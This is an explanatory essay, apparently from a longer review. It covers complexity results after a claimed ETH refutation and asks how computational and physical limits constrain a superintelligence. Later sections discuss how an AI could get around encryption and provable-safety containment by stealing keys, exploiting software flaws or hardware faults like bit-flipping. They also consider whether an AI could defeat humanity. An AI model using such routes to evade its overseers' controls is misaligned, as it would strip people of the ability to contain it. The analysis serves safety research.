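The algorithm rewrites the agreement tests as a sum of other terms, some of them with minus signs. Each term can be evaluated quickly either by rows or by columns. Individually the terms are wrong, but their errors cancel, so the total is exact. Fast methods for multiplying matrices similarly use subtraction to save multiplications. After the merging, the problem has the same form but far fewer groups, so the algorithm can repeat the process.

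Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root of log n comes from. Each extra level of merging multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, or about 0.71, but it also squares the number of groups the algorithm needs, K, which doubles log K. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. To make the exponent ten times smaller, an algorithm with 2^20 groups would need 2^2000.

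OpenAI's algorithm reaches the same bound using polynomials, without such a tower of groups. Its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

### How large a formula has to be

A new algorithm's crossover point is the size at which it overtakes the older ones. Majdoddin calculated it for Anthropic's algorithm, as published and with several improvements. The first two rows of the table are for counting solutions, and the last compares the algorithm with the best earlier non-random method for deciding whether a solution exists.

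| Type of formula | Crossover as published | Crossover after improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^417 clauses |
| 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^552,042 clauses | 2^10,766 clauses |
| Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |

The improved figure for general formulas is an estimate, while the others rest on proofs. They all omit the smaller terms in the running time, so the true crossover points are higher. The middle row is close to the ratio at which random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Random formulas near that ratio tend to be the hardest.

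No formula of these sizes could exist. All the matter in the universe could store about 2^299 bits, and the entropy of the cosmic horizon corresponds to about 2^407 bits. Even at one bit per clause, a formula at the smallest crossover point in the table, 2^417 clauses, would need roughly a thousand times as many bits as the horizon figure.

Majdoddin also proved that better engineering would not help much. The proof covers a family called grid algorithms, which includes Anthropic's and all the improved versions. No algorithm in this family can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

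Anthropic's method handles a general formula by first translating it into a problem with about 1,250 shared bits per variable. To beat the older method, which takes 2^(0.409n) steps, it needs an exponent below 0.409/1,250, or about 0.0003, per shared bit. Majdoddin showed that a grid algorithm with K groups can't get this exponent below 1/log₂ K, so log₂ K must exceed 3,000. Each pair of groups shares at least one bit, so the number of variables must be on the order of K², or about 2^6000.

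This floor doesn't apply to every algorithm. OpenAI's algorithm is outside the family, but its main version is no different from exhaustive search below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. A second version might lower that threshold to about 2^370,000 clauses for formulas with one clause per variable, if improvements that Majdoddin could justify but not prove all work. Majdoddin also identified a kind of step, missing from grid algorithms, that ties together three or more merged groups at once. A usable crossover point would need such a step, and nobody has constructed one.

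The algorithms that were fastest before October 2026 are therefore still the fastest known for any formula that could fit in the universe. The limit of about 1,030 variables for guaranteed solutions is unchanged, and the refutation doesn't weaken any encryption key in use.

### Beyond 3-SAT

In principle, the refutation applies to every search whose answers can be checked quickly. A nondeterministic machine can guess one bit at every step, and it succeeds if any series of guesses leads to acceptance. An ordinary computer can imitate t steps of this machine by trying all 2^t series of guesses. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) proved in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that 2^O(t/√log t) steps are enough.

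Strassle and Subercaseaux cut the machine's run into short blocks and try each of the relatively few ways the machine could move around its memory between blocks. Each one gives a chain of small checking problems, to which the new algorithms apply directly. Translating the whole run into a 3-SAT formula doesn't give the same result, because the standard translation needs about t log t variables, and the extra logarithm cancels the saving.

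The theorem is consistent with the proof that an unstructured search has to try candidates one at a time, because that proof applies only when the checking program is a black box, and the new method needs the program's actual instructions. Strassle and Subercaseaux note that the theorem is false for machines that can consult certain black boxes, including a random one.

### Which hardness assumptions survive

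Researchers had relied on ETH to explain why they couldn't find faster algorithms for many problems, from planning routes to coloring maps. Brunner and colleagues showed that an older assumption can replace it in most cases. That assumption is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which is equivalent to the newer Weak ETH. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero.

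The hypothesis rules out an exponent of n^0.99 but allows n/log n. It also allows the algorithms of October 2026, whose exponents are almost n because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

Most of the old results survive with slightly weaker exponents. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point once in a flat network, where no links cross, is NP-complete. Translating a formula of size s into such a network can produce about s² points, because the translation replaces every crossing with extra points. Under ETH, the exponent of the running time therefore had to be at least about √n for a network of n points. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, it has to be at least n^(0.5−ε) for every ε > 0.

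Lower bounds with a logarithm in the exponent are lost when the Satisfiability Hypothesis replaces ETH. One example uses a grid with k rows of k points, where the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than trying all k^k, or 2^(k log k), combinations. The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^O(k) steps, so the computer scientist Stefan Szeider proposed assuming separately that this problem is hard.

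Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from another assumption, about the problem of finding k points that are all linked to each other in a network of n points. Trial and error takes about n^k steps. The assumption is that the power of n must grow with k in any algorithm's running time, so the effect of k can't be confined to a separate factor. Molter used it to recover many of the old results and prove seven more.

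These are all assumptions about how the work grows with the size of the input. Even if they are true, they don't guarantee that any particular formula with 2,000 variables is hard.

### Problems that provably need exponential time

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm exists. A simple example is deciding whether a program of length n stops within 2^n steps. Running the program gives the answer, but it can take 2^n steps.

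No polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a program halts within 2^n steps, where n is the length of the input, for the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. If such an algorithm existed, a program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. Because the algorithm is fast, the program would have time to do this within the 2^n steps, so the prediction would be wrong.

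In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein extended this result to chess. They showed how to translate any question of this kind into a position on a large enough board, with more pieces but the usual moves, so that White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Deciding who wins on an n × n board therefore takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with some power of n. John Robson proved the same for checkers and for Go under Japanese rules.

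Chess on large boards is probably not in NP. A winning strategy has to include a reply to everything Black might do, and a game can last exponentially many moves, so nobody knows a short proof that White wins. This doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has a fixed number of positions.

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved how large a circuit must be to decide whether statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them are true. One such statement is "for every finite set, some number is not in it." Any circuit that correctly decides all such statements up to 610 symbols long, or about half a page, needs at least 10^125 logic gates. Running it once would take at least 100,000 times as many operations as the universe could have performed. Unlike the crossover points for 3-SAT, this number is a proven minimum for circuits of every design.

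Uncomputable problems, such as Turing's halting problem, are harder still, although individual cases can be solved. The busy beaver problem is to find the most steps that a very simple machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. No program can solve it for every number of states, but in 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps.

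For six states the answer is unknown. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of 15 tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) before it stops. Nobody could ever run it to the end, but mathematicians know that it stops because they analyzed the pattern in its behavior.

### What an answer to P versus NP would change

The refutation of ETH leaves P versus NP open, because the new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time. If P equals NP, then 3-SAT and every other problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. A practical polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would transform planning and design, and it would break every cipher whose keys are much shorter than its messages.

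But the algorithm might be useless. If it took n^100 steps, a problem with 16 variables would need more steps than the universe could perform, while trying every setting of those variables takes 65,536 steps.

Levin already described an algorithm that, if P equals NP, would find a solution to every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks every answer they produce. A 400-bit program gets only 1/2^400 of the time, so if the shortest fast program for 3-SAT were that long, Levin's algorithm would run it too slowly to be of any practical use.

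Even if P equals NP, chess on n × n boards would still take exponential time and the halting problem would still be uncomputable, because neither proof depends on that question.

Most researchers expect P and NP to be different. A proof that they are would show that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time on some formulas, but it wouldn't set a limit for formulas of any given size. It would still allow an algorithm that takes 1.0001^n steps on formulas with n variables, which could solve any formula with up to 2.7 million variables in 10^120 operations.

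A proof that P ≠ NP would not prove that any cipher is secure, because P and NP are defined by a problem's hardest cases, and a cipher needs nearly all of its keys to be hard to find.

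## How far do these limits constrain a superintelligent system?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms both individual humans and large groups of experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a rough threshold, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires the system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, in a tenth of the time or less.

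A superintelligent system would still have to obey the laws of physics and logic. Some researchers see this as an opportunity, because a defense that relies only on those laws would hold against any opponent, however clever. Others argue that the same limits will keep AI from getting far ahead of people.

### A key the universe could not guess

In *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro put the visible universe's total at 10^122 operations, or about 2^406. Since that is too few to try every 500-bit key, Omohundro concluded that people can design infrastructure today that will still constrain future superintelligences. The post's example key has 84 characters, each one of 64 possibilities (6 bits), for a total of 504 bits.

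The conclusion is right for a classical computer that can only guess. With 10^120 guesses, the chance of hitting a random 500-bit key is about 3 in 10^31. But Omohundro also applied the conclusion to a quantum computer the size of the universe, which could use Grover's algorithm to find a key of about 600 bits. Adding 24 characters to the key would make it long enough to resist that search too.

The key also has to be random, and Omohundro's example looks as if someone typed it by hand. The letter L, in upper or lower case, appears 11 times, while a random key of that length would contain two or three. An attacker who suspected this would first try the patterns people tend to type, and might need far fewer than 2^504 guesses.

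A superintelligence would probably defeat encryption without guessing the key. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption, and Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists the methods: the agency intercepts computers in the mail and plants bugs in them, taps fiber-optic cables, steals private keys and puts backdoors into software. AI systems are already good at finding software flaws. Genewein and colleagues mention one that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand Linux bugs that let an ordinary user take control of the machine. An AI can also find a weakness in the cryptographic scheme itself, as Claude did with HAWK.

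A long random key protects only against guessing. An opponent that can't guess the key will look for a way to steal it or bypass it.

### Can a proof hold against any intelligence?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a broader barrier. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false statement, so people could refuse to run anything that doesn't come with a proof of safety. Their scheme has four parts:

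1. People write a specification, which states precisely what a program must never do.
2. An AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A simple checker, which no AI is allowed to write, verifies every step of the proof.
4. Computers, drones and DNA synthesizers refuse to run any program whose proof fails.

The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for the proof language MetaMath runs in time proportional to the proof's length and fits in 300 lines of code. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how the AI found it.

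When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best AI systems could prove about 83% of a standard set of theorems. They said the two really hard steps were writing verified code and proving it correct. AI has since become much better at proofs, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof. Writing the right specification and connecting the proof to the physical world remain hard.

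Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that safety requires proof. Kurt Gödel showed that every statement true in all cases has a proof. A computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

This argument overlooks how much computation a search can take. A proof may exist but be too long to write down, for example if it has to check every state of a 64-byte memory. A violation can be just as hard to find. Nobody can prove that a lock that opens for one random 500-bit key will never be opened, because a lucky guess would open it. Omohundro's own 2014 argument shows that the lock is safe from guessing in practice, but its designers can prove only that a break-in is extremely unlikely. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about probabilities among the problems still to be solved.

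Proofs of this kind also depend on cryptography. For example, the hardware Tegmark and Omohundro propose would check digital signatures, whose security is unproved.

### Where the proof meets the world

A proof covers a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Programs assume, for example, that a bit in memory stays the same until something writes to it. In 2014 researchers found that a program could flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighboring rows. An attacker could use this effect to break a system whose security proof is correct but ignores it.

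Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised." For some proofs this is a remote worry. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a signed challenge within a millisecond, round trip, it must be within 150 kilometers of whoever sent the challenge. This relies on the speed of light, which is about as safe an assumption as physics offers. But it also relies on the secret key staying inside the chip, which depends on how the chip is engineered.

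Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this. They want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, and sensors whose readings people can trust, but neither exists yet. An attacker could also disable devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering by deliberately triggering the erasure.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars to show how little a software proof covers. Engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software on every earlier mission would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

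Biology is much harder to model. Dickson points out that a 2022 simulation of one very simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A reader of Dickson's article replied that the actual proposals are narrower. A DNA synthesizer that blocks listed pathogens only has to recognize their sequences, not model the human body. Such a guarantee is realistic, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

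Proofs can therefore be firm barriers when people can state exactly what they want to prevent and the physical assumptions are simple. "This program never reads that file" is a good candidate for such a proof, but "this AI never harms anyone" is not, because nobody can write it as a formula.

### Do hard problems cap intelligence?

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits on a superintelligence: physics, complexity theory, logic, the time that real experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, and incomplete information about the world. They conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent," but add that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing aging or simulating a whole human brain, is possible.

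The technologist Ramez Naam tried to draw a stronger conclusion from complexity theory. He argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing a mind is probably one of them. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of ability. An AI of intelligence 2, twice that of the team that built it, could then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, only 70% of its own level. Each generation would be weaker than the last, so there would be no runaway growth.

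Gwern objected that an AI could at least copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam's calculation holds the amount of computing fixed, but an AI that needed four times the effort for the next step could run on four times as many chips.

The more general version of the argument starts from the fact that, even with the best guaranteed method for 3-SAT, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 26 more variables. If most real tasks were like this, a vastly more powerful AI would solve only slightly larger problems than people do. If the rewards were also only slightly larger, AI would not change the world much.

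Gwern disputes nearly every step. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that even if P and NP are different, this rules out only a deterministic algorithm that quickly solves every case of a hard problem. An AI can use random choices, handle only the cases it meets, or accept an answer that is nearly the best. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

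An AI can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot doesn't have to see as well as a person if the owner puts barcodes on the floor so it can tell where it is. Chess and Go are also hard in theory, but programs have long played them better than any human.

A small advantage can also bring a large reward. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If every game had a winner, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Companies and armies also compete over many rounds, so a small edge in each can add up to a decisive one. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours.

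A reader replied on the LessWrong page for Gwern's essay *Complexity No Bar to AI* that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. This is a fair correction, and it explains why most of Gwern's points don't apply to cryptography. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case and have no useful approximate answers. For example, an AES key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to gibberish. The attacker also can't change the problem, except by going around the cipher. Few other tasks have all these features. A drug that helps 80% of patients is valuable, for instance, and so is a nearly optimal delivery route.

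### The argument from combinatorial explosion

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies the universe's computational limits to an AI that pursues one goal at any cost, such as making paperclips. Heylighen argues that this AI would have to anticipate everything that could get in its way, from rust and earthquakes to every living person, and compare all the ways of dealing with each obstacle. The number of combinations would be "physically uncomputable" even if every particle in the universe took part. Heylighen concludes that such an AI would almost certainly never be in a position to exterminate humanity.

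The claim about exhaustive search is correct. Heylighen's example is finding the best 500-word reply to a question. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10^2150 possible replies, far beyond the universe's 10^120 operations. But language models routinely write good 500-word replies by choosing one word at a time, which takes 500 choices among 20,000 words, or ten million comparisons.

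Heylighen accepts this and attributes it to the human values that language models absorb along with human knowledge, which steer them toward sensible options. In his view, an AI with a single rigid goal would lack that guidance. But the only goal of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, was to win, and it learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, without human games or values. This would be much harder in the real world, where an AI can't play millions of practice games. Still, AlphaZero shows that a system can learn what to ignore without sharing our values, so the size of the search space is not a reliable safeguard.

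Heylighen's stronger argument is that thinking harder about the same data eventually brings diminishing returns, because the data contain only so much information. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the data. An AI that improved its own code would still need to observe and experiment to learn new facts about the world.

### How much error is unavoidable?

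Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think many tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the outcome is partly random, and that people already come close to it. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

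Forecasters often measure error as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. One who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, and so has almost no room to improve. But this minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. If better information justified a forecast of 95%, the average error would fall to about 0.05.

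Error is therefore irreducible only for a given amount of information, and an AI that reads far more than any person may have more information to forecast from. Only a comparison of actual forecasts, not physics, can show how close human forecasters are to the limit. *AI is not normal technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as refuted by evidence or soon to be. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the essay's wider claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible."

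### Weather and the cost of looking further ahead

The weather is a good test because scientists can estimate how fast errors grow. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states soon become very different. If small errors double every 1.5 days, data that are ten times more accurate delay the point at which the forecast becomes useless by

1.5 days × log₂ 10 = 1.5 × 3.32 ≈ 5 days

Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are now useful for about ten days. Experiments with high-resolution models suggest that starting data ten times more accurate would add up to five days, and another tenfold improvement would add only another five. At that rate, thirty extra days would take data a million times more accurate, and an extra year would take data about 10^73 times more accurate. No instrument could come anywhere near the accuracy needed for the extra year, because the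 random motion of air molecules would swamp the measurement.

Better software does not remove the problem. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) points out that a good AI model of the atmosphere must also be chaotic. Noise in the starting data soon destroys the link between today's weather and the weather weeks later, so an AI has no relationship left to learn.

The exact forecasting horizon is less certain than the principle. The familiar two-week limit comes from a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, tenfold better data would add about 17 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes useful predictions at least 33 days ahead, but these were hindcasts of weather that had already happened. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions to bring the predictions closer to what actually happened, which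 a real forecaster can't do. The same starting conditions helped less in a second AI model, which suggests that part of the gain came from compensating for the first model's flaws.

But an AI doesn't always need a long forecast. Gwern cites an idea attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will lean in a minute, but almost anyone can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. A system that could observe and act quickly enough might steer some chaotic processes that it could not predict. It would need a way to act on the process, and its measurement errors would have to be smaller than its corrections.

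### How much room is there above the brain?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit for room temperature, the same power would be enough to erase

20 watts ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 calculations per second. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a calculation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits, which is 32 to 160 bits for 32-bit numbers. By these estimates, a computer running on 20 watts at Landauer's limit could perform roughly 4,000 to 200,000 times as many calculations per second as the brain.

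| System | Rate per second | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 watts | 10^15 to 10^16 | Calculations |
| Logic gates of 2023, 20 watts | 3 × 10^16 | Switches |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K, 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 | Bits erased |
| One kilogram of atoms | 10^40 | Bit flips |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 5.4 × 10^50 | Elementary operations |

A single calculation takes many switches, so the brain is still more efficient than today's chips. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the brain is orders of magnitude more efficient than AI.

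*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) places the brain close to the limit. It puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 calculations per second and counts 128 erased bits for each, which takes at least 2.4 watts at body temperature. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so it would be 1.26 times above the limit. But the count of 128 bits assumes that the brain works with 64-bit numbers, and nothing suggests that signals between neurons are anywhere near that precise. With 16 erased bits per calculation, the brain would be ten times above the limit.

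Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) found that simulating every synapse separately on 20 watts would come within a factor of 17 of the limit. Sandberg's value for the limit was less than half the correct one, so the corrected factor is about seven. A detailed copy of a brain may therefore never run on much less power than the original. But an AI that did the same work differently would not have to simulate every synapse.

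A machine can also be larger than a brain and use more power. The brains of all eight billion people use about 160 gigawatts, and the world's data centers used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. A system as efficient as the brain but a million times faster would need 20 megawatts, the power of a small data center, and could do ten years of thinking in about five minutes. Signals inside it could travel fast enough, since light is about three million times faster than the quickest nerve signals.

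Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is a much less useful comparison. It could perform more than 10^34 elementary operations for every calculation in the brain, but only as a ball of plasma. Even a kilogram of ordinary atoms performing 10^40 operations per second would have to be almost perfectly reversible. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 200 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

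### Does more speed mean more intelligence?

Physics leaves a lot of room for faster thinking, but speed is not the same as intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog that thought much faster would still never beat a decent human at chess. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing power, from an intelligence explosion, in which machines gain new abilities. If a simulated society and its simulated surroundings ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down.

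Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measures it with a score between 0 and 1 that gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An idealized agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by considering every computable explanation of what it has seen. No computer can run AIXI, and real machines could only approach its score.

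In a simple enough world, a maximum score would rule out an intelligence explosion. In tic-tac-toe, a player who never makes a mistake can't improve, no matter how much computing power it has. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can calculate it, so there is still room to improve. The real world offers far more room than chess, and Hutter sees no good reason to think humans are near the top of the scale.

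A small rise in a score can also matter a great deal. A system that avoids serious mistakes 99% of the time makes ten times as many as one that avoids them 99.9% of the time, though their scores differ by less than one percentage point. Similarly, Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings show steady progress, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

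### What would stop an intelligence explosion first?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Ord identifies several ceilings that could end this process:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and could lose an unfair game or fail to predict a chaotic system.
- The resources within reach allow only so much intelligence, and expansion beyond the solar system would be slow.
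- Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms.
- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- The first system may have flaws that stop its progress before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

The limits on energy, speed and memory mostly concern the second and third items, and they leave a lot of room for improvement. The energy efficiency of today's AI chips would have to double 18 to 25 more times to reach Landauer's limit. But if AI sped up hardware development until efficiency doubled every month, chips would reach the limit in about two years. Further gains would then require more power or reversible computers.

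Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform, but not how much useful thinking it can get from each one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. If this continued for ten years, the same performance would take about 1/59,000 as many operations as it does today.

Ord argues that the length of each round of improvement is a more immediate constraint. For abilities to grow without limit in a finite time, the length of the rounds has to approach zero. Suppose that the first round takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter. Infinitely many rounds then fit into five years. But if no round can take less than a month, they stop getting shorter after 18 rounds, a little over four years in. From then on, if each round makes the system 10% better, its abilities grow only exponentially,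 doubling about every seven months.

Some rounds of improvement are hard to shorten. Ord notes that developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades and improving a model's main training run takes months, while adjusting the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, then stay at a high rate, and finally level off. AI's abilities could level off far above human ability and still be far below any physical limit.

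### What the limits forbid and what they allow

Some feats are impossible for any intelligence, others break no known limit, and for the rest nobody knows. The table sorts some examples.

| Feat | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for every program whether it will stop | Forbidden | Turing's proof applies to every computer |
| Prove a false theorem to a sound, correctly built checker | Forbidden | No valid proof of it exists |
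| Beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe | Forbidden | Perfect play never loses |
| Read a properly used one-time pad without the key | Forbidden | Every message of the same length is equally possible |
| Find a random 700-bit key purely by testing guesses | Forbidden, if the estimates of the universe's computing power hold | Even a universe-sized quantum computer could search only about 600 bits |
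| Forecast the weather on a particular day a year ahead | Forbidden, if errors double every 1.5 days | It would take data about 10^73 times more accurate |
| Think a million times faster than a person | Not forbidden | 20 megawatts would be enough at the brain's efficiency |
| Run more human-level minds than there are people | Not forbidden | At the brain's efficiency, this takes about 160 gigawatts |
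| Plan nearly perfect routes through millions of cities | Not forbidden | Approximate methods already come close |
| Break into a computer without breaking its cipher | Not forbidden | Software has flaws, and people make mistakes |
| Find a fast attack on AES | Unknown | Nobody has proved that none exists |
| Solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time | Unknown | P versus NP is open |
| Forecast elections far better than the best human teams | Unknown | Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is avoidable |
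| Cure aging | Unknown | No known law forbids it, but it depends on biology that nobody fully understands |
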